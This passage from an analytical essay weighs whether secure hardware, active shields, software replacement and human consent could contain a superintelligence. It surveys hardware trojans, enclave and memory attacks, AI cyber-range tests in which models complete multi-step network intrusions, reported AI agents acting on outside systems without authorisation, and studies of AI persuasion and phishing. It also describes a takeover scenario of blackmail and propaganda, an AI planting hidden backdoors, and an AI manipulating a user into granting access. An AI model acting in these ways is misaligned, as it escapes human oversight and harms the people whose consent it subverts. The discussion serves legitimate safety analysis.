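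A superintelligence could work out the weak points of each type of memory faster than people can, and plan exactly which bits to change. But it could not disturb cells that are robust enough, and people can make memory more robust by refreshing its charges more often. The ETH Zurich group stopped their own attack by refreshing three times as often, which slowed test programs by about 8%. Memory with error correction can also repair single changed bits, though researchers have beaten some versions of it.

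### Circuits altered before delivery

A chip can also contain a deliberately planted flaw, known as a *hardware trojan*. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built one about the size of a single logic gate, a basic building block of a processor. It slowly stores charge from a nearby wire. Only a very unusual series of instructions fills it, and it then gives the attacker's program full control. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it.

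A hardware trojan breaks the assumption that the chip in the machine matches its design. A proof that the design is correct doesn't help, because the factory can add the trojan afterwards. The designer or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks could also add it. The supporters' book points out that most research on secure hardware, including CHERI, deals with what happens to a chip after it leaves the factory.

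The book also says that US authorities have probably used national security letters to make Intel and AMD install trapdoors. It gives no direct evidence, and such letters are a legal tool for demanding records from a company, not changes to its products. However, a determined government would have other methods, such as placing an engineer on the design team.

A superintelligence would have to get involved early to tamper with a chip, because chips take years to design and months to make. Engineers already use AI tools to lay out circuits. If they let a superintelligence do this, it could hide a change among billions of transistors where no human would find it. This gives people a reason to keep some older chips for their most important locks, even though those chips are slower and may have accidental flaws.

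### Correct hardware and credible hardware

Supporters concede that no manufacturer can build hardware that is both competitive and credibly correct. An honest company might well make a chip without a trojan, but it has no easy way to convince a distrustful customer that the chip is clean. Two AIs and a human who want to rely on the same machine are in that customer's position.

One defense against hardware trojans is to buy chips from several suppliers and compare their results. Suppose Ruth runs each calculation on three chips from different makers and accepts the majority answer. If each chip has a 10% chance of containing a trojan, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is 2.8%. Two of them would also have to give the same wrong answer to outvote the third. So she gets a much more reliable result for about three times the price.

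But all three chips now have her data, and one bad chip is enough to leak it. The chance that at least one is bad is 27.1%, so her secrets are less safe than before. The chips may not be independent either, since rival companies often use the same factory or design software.

Public blockchains take replication much further. On Ethereum, thousands of computers repeat each transaction, and an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of them to change the outcome. This suits a ledger that everyone may read. Running a hospital this way would be far too expensive, and it would make patients' records public unless the hospital added a lot of cryptography.

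A third option uses a reprogrammable chip, on which the buyer sets up the circuits after purchase. If she places them at random, the manufacturer can't know which part of the chip will do the sensitive work, so it has no obvious place to put the trojan. A 2006 comparison found that circuits built purely from such a chip's general-purpose logic took up about 40 times as much area as on ordinary chips and ran three to four times slower. The buyer also has to be able to trust the software that chooses the random layout.

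Finally, a machine can produce a mathematical proof that it carried out a calculation correctly, and anyone can check the proof on a computer they trust. Producing the proof often takes thousands of times as much work as the calculation. The proof also doesn't stop the machine from leaking the data it processed.

The book expresses the hope that people will accept these drawbacks where credibility is valuable enough, such as in cryptocurrency trading. That seems right for a few critical locks, such as the one on a power station's controls, but most computers would still run on hardware that their users have to trust without being able to check it.

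### When the attacker owns the machine

Much of the world's computing runs on machines that belong to someone other than the user. A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a processor that hides a customer's program and data from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave stores in memory. It can also sign a statement, called an *attestation*, that a remote customer can use to check which program is running and that the hardware is genuine.

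Ruth could use an enclave to hide her records from a cloud company, and an AI that rents computers could use one to hide its own workings from their owner. Both would be assuming that the owner can't learn anything by handling the hardware.

In autumn 2025, researchers in Europe and the United States broke that assumption by fitting small devices between the processor and its memory. One device cost about $50. Another, for the newest type of server memory, cost less than $1,000 and let the researchers extract the keys used to sign attestations. With those keys, they could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attacks worked because the processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer could recognise repeats. In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA showed that the operator of an AMD server could tamper with a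 protected program without touching the hardware.

In response to the 2025 attacks, Intel and AMD said their products were never meant to resist someone with physical access. Stronger encryption exists, but it takes up memory and time. Intel's first enclaves had better protection but could cover only about 128 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover the hundreds of gigabytes that servers need.

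A superintelligence could infer more than a human could from the same pattern of encrypted traffic. It would still need someone or something to install the device, perhaps a robot or a technician who thought he was doing a routine repair.

The owner can also switch the machine off, and an intruder can steal it or threaten whoever has the password. Software cannot prevent any of this. Encryption can make a stolen disk unreadable, and people can split the key into five shares so that any three are enough to decrypt it. An attacker then has to find and coerce three people, perhaps in different countries. Splitting the key makes everyday access slower, and if three of the five people lose their shares, nobody can get in. It also doesn't stop anyone from destroying the machine.

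Physical force currently favours humans. People own the data centres and power stations, so an AI's boundary lasts only as long as those owners respect it. If AIs came to run factories and direct robots, the advantage could move to them. Intelligence would help them a great deal in planning many simultaneous break-ins, though it would add little to the force used in each one.

### Digital walls and physical walls

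The supporters' book says that a strong enough force can break any physical wall, but that perfect boundaries in software are "cheap and plentiful", because processors already keep programs apart and good programming languages keep objects apart. It adds that people can become increasingly confident that they have built a perfect system, but never certain.

Taken literally, the contrast is false. A digital wall is a pattern of charges in a chip, and every attack described above is a way to get at those charges. The mathematical description of the wall is perfect, but the wall's actual protection depends on the chip.

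A weaker version still holds, and it depends on the book's point about cost. A burglar has to visit each house, while malware can attack a billion computers for nearly the same price as one. Suppose it costs £10,000 to send a team to tamper with one computer. Tampering with a million costs £10 billion. If a software flaw that works on all of them costs £5 million to find, the attacker pays £5 per computer. Closing every such flaw forces the attacker back to £10,000 per computer, which most attackers can't afford for a million computers.

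Spectre and Rowhammer exploit physical effects in hardware, but a program can trigger them remotely, and millions of machines contain the same model of chip. Exploiting them therefore takes as little effort as a software attack, so it is more useful to classify attacks by whether they require someone to be present than by whether they target hardware. Attacks that require presence can still be worth the effort when many systems protected by software are in one place, because a single bomb at a data centre breaches the protections of all of them.

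The book says that a network can carry only bits, not violence, if one ignores its links with the physical world. A superintelligence would have no reason to ignore these links, through which bits already steer cars and open valves.

### Watchers that watch each other

Supporters propose to counter physical force with an *active shield*, a widespread network of sensors and machines that detects an attack and stops it. The idea comes from Drexler's 1986 book. Peterson and colleagues originally applied it to weapons made with biotechnology or nanotechnology, which someone could build in a small laboratory. The same network could in principle protect power stations, data centres and homes from robots.

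A shield strong enough to do this would itself be dangerous, so the plan is for the watchers to belong to different parties and watch each other. If one misbehaves, the others combine to disable it. With nine equally strong watchers, a single rogue would face eight opponents, but five acting together would outnumber the other four and could divide up everyone else's property, as the European powers did in Africa. Nine watchers with the same flawed chip might also go wrong together, so the shield needs diverse hardware, at the prices given above.

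Peterson and her co-authors say that a working shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force". This is an odd goal for a proposal meant to keep power divided. In their later book, they admit they greatly fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover. They argue that robots and sensors will spread anyway, and that people should try to shape the resulting system.

The shield keeps intruders away from the hardware of secure computers, but it also needs secure computers in order to follow its own rules. This mutual dependence isn't necessarily fatal, since each could support the other once both are in place, but nobody has said what would support them until then. The shield must also trust its sensors. Even a perfectly secure program will respond to an attack that never happened if it receives a false report of one.

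Moving to a world protected by shields may be the hardest part. If two rival states both design a shield, each has reason to fear that the other will finish first and be able to strike without risking retaliation. Each may then attack early, even though neither wants a war. Peterson and her co-authors would like all parties to design the system in the open and deploy it on the same day. They see some hope in nanotechnology because engineers can simulate it long before they can build it, which leaves time to prepare. But they think people are unlikely to use that time well, and they see no simple answer to the danger of a first strike.

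### Inspection without surveillance

A shield has to know a great deal about what people are doing. In July 2024, Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* argued that people can be defended without invasive surveillance. It proposed *structured transparency*, which means designing a system so that particular people can learn particular facts and nothing else. The supporters' book gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which alerts its handler to explosives but reveals nothing about the other contents of the bag.

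Suppose a laboratory orders DNA from a supplier. A program could compare the order with a secret list of dangerous sequences and report only "match" or "no match", which would hide the laboratory's research from the inspector and the list from the laboratory. But an inspector who is allowed unlimited questions can eventually learn almost anything, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

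Drexler wants rivals to use such inspections to reach *defensive stability*, in which each can protect itself and neither expects to gain by attacking. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later synthesis, argues that uncertainty pushes states towards cooperation and that structured transparency lets them verify their agreements. The summary of a May 2025 essay in Drexler's *AI Prospects* similarly says that radical uncertainty about AI and its military uses favours "security through cooperative stability". A state that can't tell who would win a race has some reason to prefer a deal, but it might also decide to race faster.

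The inspection program has the same problem as enclaves, because it must run on someone's computers. If it runs on the inspected party's, that party can tamper with the hardware and forge a clean report, but if it runs on the inspector's, the inspector may keep the data. A government hiding a weapons programme could easily afford the $1,000 device from 2025. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of sketches of AI tools for negotiation and monitoring, accordingly makes sharing sensitive information conditional on "secure enough AI systems".

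Failures can also be hard to notice. The other watchers can see if one watcher's robot shoots somebody, but they may see nothing if a watcher passes on private information. The encryption that protects people's privacy also makes it harder to check up on the watcher. The book accepts this difficulty without resolving it.

### How attack and defence scale

All of these defences get better with money, but so do the attacks. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides spend more, the extra spending often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

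Their simplest model concerns *zero days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Both search at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

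| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Once the defender has found all ten, the answer is zero no matter how large A becomes. This formalizes the supporters' claim that a good enough wall holds regardless of the attacker's strength.

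Physical walls can behave in the same way, though. Garfinkel and Dafoe also model an invasion along a front with ten possible points of attack, where attackers need a 2:1 advantage to break through and only one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point. If both armies have three units, the defender puts 0.3 units at each point. The attacker sends one full unit to each of three points, loses 0.6 at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total. If the defender has five units, it can put 0.5 at every point and nobody gets through. A larger invading army makes no difference, because the extra soldiers would only get in each other's way.

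So a physical wall can sometimes hold against a stronger force. In both models, the outcome depends on whether the defender can cover every point of attack. The French failed to do this in the 1930s, when they left the Belgian border out of the Maginot Line, apparently in part because of the cost. A verified kernel on an unverified chip has a similar gap. The invasion result also holds only for given weapons, and a superintelligence might invent weapons that change the 2:1 ratio.

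Missile defence seems to be different. Suppose each defending missile has a 90% chance of stopping the one it is aimed at, and any missile that gets past hits its target. With ten missiles on each side, one gets through on average, and with a hundred on each side, ten do. A defender can't fill the sky with missiles, because they would interfere with one another, so more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a swarm of defending drones might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and whether an active shield could stop hostile drones depends on it.

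Hardware fits the zero-day model less well than software does, because defenders can't always fix the flaws they find in a chip. If three of the ten flaws are in the circuits and no update can remove them, an attacker who finds all ten can keep using those three until people replace the chips. The assumption of random search is also doubtful for a superintelligence, which might find kinds of flaw that human defenders would miss however long they looked. Defenders with equally capable AI would be in a much better position. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders gain when both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

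Even if defence wins in the end, the period before that could be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, since they must then spend heavily on deterrence and any war is large. A very large offensive advantage makes war more likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less destructive. If this is right, and attackers start with a very large advantage, a slowly improving shield could make things worse before it makes them better, because it would first reduce that advantage to a moderate one.

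*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* adds that defensive technology can be destabilising, citing anti-ballistic missiles. A country that can shoot down its enemy's missiles has less to fear from retaliation, so the enemy must worry about a first strike. A half-finished shield that only one country had would cause the same worry, whatever its builders intended. Deploying the shield everywhere on the same day would avoid the problem, but rivals would have to trust each other before they had the system meant to make trust unnecessary.

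## Replacing insecure software before automated attacks outrun it

Verified kernels and better chips protect only the people who use them, so Premise 2 also requires people to deploy secure systems in time. Peterson and her co-authors are pessimistic about this part of their argument. They describe today's software as "insecurable", mainly because it relies on access lists, which patching won't change. They think people would fail to replace it wholesale even if human survival depended on it.

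### Why people don't adopt secure systems

They start with small firms. A new company with five programmers is much more likely to fail because nobody wants its product than because of a hacker, and hackers mostly go after bigger targets, so it spends its money on prototypes. Unusual security methods would also make hiring harder, since each new programmer would have to learn them. If the company grows large enough to attract attackers, it can afford to manage its insecurity, for example by paying people to watch for break-ins. Rewriting the product at that point would cost far more than building it securely at the start.

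"Best practice" reinforces this. A manager who gets hacked while using the usual products can tell the board that she did what everyone else does, an excuse she wouldn't have if she had tried an experimental kernel. Peterson and her co-authors expect a major breach to make matters worse, because frightened organisations will spend even more on the methods that have just failed.

Small firms' protection depends on attacks being expensive. An attack is worth making if p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, L is the attacker's gain if it succeeds and c is the cost. If a human team costs $20,000 and succeeds half the time, it will ignore any firm with less than $40,000 to steal. If software can do the same work for $200, the threshold drops to $400. The British business secretary, Liz Kendall, warned in April 2026 that criminals would target companies "of every size" (Computer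 Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). If she is right, small firms are losing their main reason to put off security, though many will probably just buy the usual products.

### Growing the new system inside the old one

Supporters propose a gradual replacement that they call *genetic takeover*, a term from biology. People build the new system inside the old one, where it has to compete, and switch to it once it is widespread enough. Personal computers similarly complemented mainframes at first and later displaced most of them. Supporters also point to earthquake codes, which require owners to reinforce unsafe buildings when they renovate, rather than demolish them all.

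Old programs can keep running in the meantime if engineers confine them, as they did with Linux on DARPA's helicopter. Capsicum, a restricted form of Unix, lets programs use capabilities within a familiar operating system. In 2007, Miller joined the standards committee for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and he has worked since then to make the language suitable for object capabilities. A secure version called SES still runs much existing JavaScript.

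Secure software seems more like earthquake protection than the personal computer. People bought personal computers because they were cheap and useful, but a secure kernel looks no different from an insecure one until somebody attacks it. Earthquake codes work because they are compulsory. Gradual replacement may therefore need laws, or insurers who refuse to cover old designs, though Peterson and her co-authors don't expect much from governments.

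Google's Android gives some evidence that the gradual method can work. Its engineers began writing new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. But the change took six years at a company that controls its own code, and it addressed only one kind of flaw. A program written in Rust can still have far more access than its task requires.

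### Cryptocurrency as a hostile environment

Peterson and her co-authors see a more hopeful example in cryptocurrency, where a thief who finds a flaw in a blockchain program can often take the money immediately and the victims have no bank to refund them. They quote Chris Allen's remark that Bitcoin has "a $100 billion bug bounty", meaning a reward for anyone who can break it. They argue that weak systems in this environment fail early and visibly, so only bulletproof ones survive.

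Thieves stole about $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in The Straits Times' *North Korea stole $2.57b of crypto in 2025, report says*. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) puts losses at $8.74 billion for the first ten months of 2026, up from $2.51 billion in the same months of 2025. Trackers count losses differently. Most of the increase in Frances's figures came from one night in October, when thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange.

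Frances points out that without Binance, the 2026 total would be about 5% lower than the 2025 one. That comparison is a bit generous because it leaves in the largest theft of 2025, $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Without the largest theft in each year, losses more than doubled, from about $1.1 billion to about $2.4 billion. The number of attacks rose from 120 to 325, which fits the idea that cheaper attacks make smaller targets worthwhile. But Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) cautions that AI tools also help researchers notice thefts they would once have missed.

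Supporters can take some encouragement from how the thieves got in. Flaws in code accounted for nearly four in five attacks in the first half of 2026, but misused keys accounted for about $790 million of the $1.1 billion stolen, according to figures in CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*. The Binance thieves used a compromised laptop and manipulated the system for approving transactions, the company's co-chief executive said in The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). Protos also quotes a security specialist who thinks the blockchain programs themselves have "improved dramatically". So exposed code probably gets better under constant attack, and thieves turn to the people and office computers around it.

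But weak systems often survive. Binance set aside $6.34 billion of its own money to cover the losses, and companies that issue digital dollars froze about half of what the thieves took. iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* describes how, after an attacker robbed a lending service called Tectonic, the operators of its blockchain reversed 114 minutes of transactions. These rescues help customers, but they weaken the selection that was supposed to leave only bulletproof systems. Flaws can also stay hidden for years. iProUP links losses of $115 million in 2026 to a mistake that Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin keys, had contained since 2021.

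### How good automated attackers have become

Peterson and her co-authors wrote in 2022 that AI had already passed the threshold for a coordinated attack on civilisation that would not depend on human attention. Their evidence was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between programs that attack and defend software automatically. The final took place in August 2016, according to the National Academies' *Securing the Internet of Things*, though Peterson and her co-authors date the contest to 2018. The winner, Mayhem, found an unfamiliar flaw without seeing the source code and worked out how to exploit and defend against it. It then lost a contest against human teams, although it exploited one flaw that none of them managed to.

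That result was remarkable, but it came from a contest, and the claim about civilisation was premature. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* reported that early in 2026 the International AI Safety Report still found AI systems unable to carry out long, multi-stage attacks reliably, but that finding was soon out of date.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI systems on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in April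 2026.

| Reported | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Later version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Later version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | None |
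| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. The length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and the newest models succeed at almost all the long tasks, so the tests can no longer measure these models well.

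The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network. Zero Energy is harder because it has single sign-on, special workstations for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

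This result supports the complaint about best practice, because Zero Energy is roughly what a careful company gets by following standard advice with standard Windows software. The support is limited. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, no human or AI was watching for intruders, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In September 2026, the testing company Irregular had found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's own fully hardened targets, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither test shows how a network built on object capabilities would have done.

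Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The problem also extends beyond tests. Several developers reported in 2026 that their AI agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*.

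The ability to attack doesn't always lead to damage. Sceptics mentioned in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* observe that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. Most people with access to such a model don't want to cause one, and its developer can refuse dangerous requests. This is reassuring for now, but premise 2 has to hold against an AI that might want to attack and that no developer controls.

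### Finding and repairing flaws

Defenders can use the same models. A company could pay $168 to have a model attack its network before a criminal does, then close the route it found. It would also have its own source code, which many attackers lack. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than an earlier Anthropic model, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, because anyone can read the code.

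Software repair has improved too. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. TechRadar reports that by late 2026, two British government pilots had helped officials find and patch more than 1,000 flaws in government systems.

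A patch helps only once people install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). A hospital can't easily follow that advice for a medical scanner that runs on ten-year-old software. The NCSC has also proposed a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents look for weaknesses and others respond to attacks as they happen. A security executive quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* warns that in places such as hospitals, the wrong automatic response could be as disruptive as the attack.

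### Translating old code and proving it correct

Repair leaves the old design in place, so genetic takeover also needs easier ways to replace software, which AI may provide. In February 2026, Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, reported that he had used AI tools to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. It took him about two weeks, and he estimated that it would have taken months by hand. He directed the work closely and could check that the old and new versions produced identical output, which helps catch translation mistakes. But a faithful translation also keeps any mistakes in the original design.

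Machine-checked proofs would go further. In September 2025, researchers including the physicist Max Tegmark asked language models to write programs for thousands of formal specifications and prove that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. Most of these programs were small. Early in 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger example, in which Claude rewrote a common file-compression library and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

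Even if AI cut the work needed for proofs by a factor of 100, Heiser's square rule implies that the same amount of work would cover a specification only ten times as long. The hospital's software would still take 1,100 person-years to verify.

Proofs also help when people don't trust the AI writing the software. A superintelligence asked to repair the world's software could leave itself a way in that human reviewers might never find. If it has to prove that its code meets a specification, people need to trust only the specification and the program that checks the proof, both of which can be far smaller than the software. The AI can still exploit anything the specification leaves out.

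### When defence gains ground

Suppose a large organisation adds 100 exploitable flaws to its software each month and removes 10% of the existing ones. The number of flaws settles at 100 / 0.10 = 1,000. If AI doubles the removal rate, the number falls to 500. But if AI also helps programmers write three times as much code of the same quality, they add 300 flaws a month, and the number rises to 300 / 0.20 = 1,500. The total falls only if the removal rate grows by a larger factor than the supply of new flaws. Safer languages and proofs reduce that supply, and faster patching raises the removal rate.

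Even 500 flaws may be too many, since an attacker may need only one. Least authority therefore has to limit what each flaw exposes, and old programs that nobody can repair have to run in sandboxes or go offline.

Defenders also need time with the best models before attackers get them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave large technology companies early access to Mythos so that they could fix flaws first. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that models anyone can download and modify were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects such models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A few months is long enough to patch a browser, but Android needed six years to deal with most of one kind of flaw. If owners replaced a tenth of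 the world's remaining insecure systems each year, 59% of today's would still be in use after five years.

How attacks arrive will also affect whether organisations replace insecure software. Peterson and her co-authors see some value in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, because it hits one organisation at a time and gives its owners a reason to rebuild while everything else still works. They fear a simultaneous attack on many systems, which could destroy the economy that would have to pay for replacements. Gradual replacement works best if attacks are damaging enough to change what people buy but mild enough to survive, and nobody can control how damaging they will be. Governments and insurers could create some of the same pressure by making organisations pay for insecure designs before an attack.

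Defenders currently seem able to protect a few important systems well, particularly new ones whose owners can afford the work. The evidence doesn't suggest that they will replace most of the world's software before much stronger attackers arrive. Even a well-protected system still carries out its authorised users' commands, and an attacker may find it easier to manipulate those users than to break into the system.

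## Human consent under superhuman persuasion

Ruth's limited calendar rejects any message it wasn't built to accept, but Ruth can always give the service more access. If it persuades her to give it a reference to her email too, the system will treat that reference like any other.

Foresight Institute comes close to this problem in the AI chapter of its book supporting the strategy. It asks readers to imagine that people have achieved computer security, then returns to a takeover scenario from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's AI starts by breaking into insecure computers, then blackmails people, pays them, spreads propaganda and promises power to world leaders. Secure software would block the break-ins, but an AI that already had a legitimate way to talk to people could begin with the later steps.

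Premise 3, that voluntary deals benefit both sides, faces two objections that need different answers. First, an AI could talk people into giving up authority. Second, people make predictable mistakes even when nobody misleads them, so a deal both sides freely accept can still leave one worse off.

### What counts as consent

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) gives a definition of consent that has been influential in medical ethics. A person consents when she intentionally authorises something, substantially understands what she is authorising, and is not under anyone else's control. The last two conditions come in degrees, since no patient understands everything about an operation and other people influence almost every decision.

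Suppose the service requests access to Ruth's email. *Informing* her means giving her true, relevant facts and leaving the decision to her, while *persuading* her means offering reasons to get a particular answer. The two are hard to separate when the service chooses the facts. It might tell her thirty true things in favour of granting access and leave out the three that count against it. She learns something from each one, but she may understand the decision less well than if she had heard three facts from each side.

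Philosophers disagree about when influence becomes *manipulation*. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, says that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulators themselves accept. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe it as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone decides. Suppose an AI service notices that Ruth, one of its users, agrees to almost anything late on Thursdays, so it waits until ten o'clock on a Thursday night to make a complete and honest request. It gives her only good reasons, but at a time it chose because she would weigh them badly. Both accounts seem to count this as manipulation. The second would be harder to apply if the service told her why it had waited, because the influence would no longer be hidden.

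*Deceiving* someone means intentionally causing a false belief. Manipulation often doesn't require one, because guilt and flattery also work with true statements. The distinction is hard to apply to a machine because nobody currently knows how to find out whether it has feelings. If the service tells Ruth that a refusal would hurt its feelings when it has none, it is deceiving her. If it does have feelings, and mentions them only because guilt works on her, it is manipulating her with a true statement.

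*Coercing* someone means getting her agreement by a threat. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick separates threats from offers by asking whether refusing would leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Suppose the service has run Ruth's calendar for free for three years, and she can no longer manage without it. It now says it will stop unless it gets her email. This is a threat compared with what she has come to expect, but it may only be ending a favour compared with what the service owes her. Another philosopher, Alan Wertheimer, argued in a 1987 book that such cases depend on what each party has a right to, which again raises the question of who draws the boundaries.

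Coercion generally invalidates consent, as does deception about something that matters to the decision, while honest persuasion leaves it valid. How much manipulation it takes to invalidate consent is disputed. These distinctions all depend on motives, rights or states of mind, which a computer can't determine from a capability reference, because it receives the same instruction from the same authorised user in every case.

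### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of skilled human in four experiments, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI, without being told which. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

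The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table gives the average shift in agreement, in points, compared with the control group.

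| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the two experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

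In the fourth experiment, people received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's main advantage was probably that it could say more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

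The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). This is worrying for the "substantial understanding" part of consent, because people who had absorbed falsehoods felt they had learned something.

Earlier trials had similar results. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and a different group tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Tailoring messages to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive, which is mildly reassuring about an AI that has a lot of information about its user.

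People with firm views are harder to persuade. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing harmful consent in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They paid people for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The AI was more persuasive in both directions, and the people it misled earned less by agreeing with it.

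### Phishing and handing over decisions

Criminals already attack secure systems by persuading their users. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, published in late 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent 101 volunteers one of several kinds of email and counted who clicked the link. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click. Messages that human experts wrote for each recipient got 54%, as did messages that an AI researched and wrote by itself. With only about 25 people in each group, small differences mean little, and people who click a link don't necessarily give away their passwords. But the AI needed almost no human labour to match the experts, so criminals can now send personal messages to people who were previously not worth the effort.

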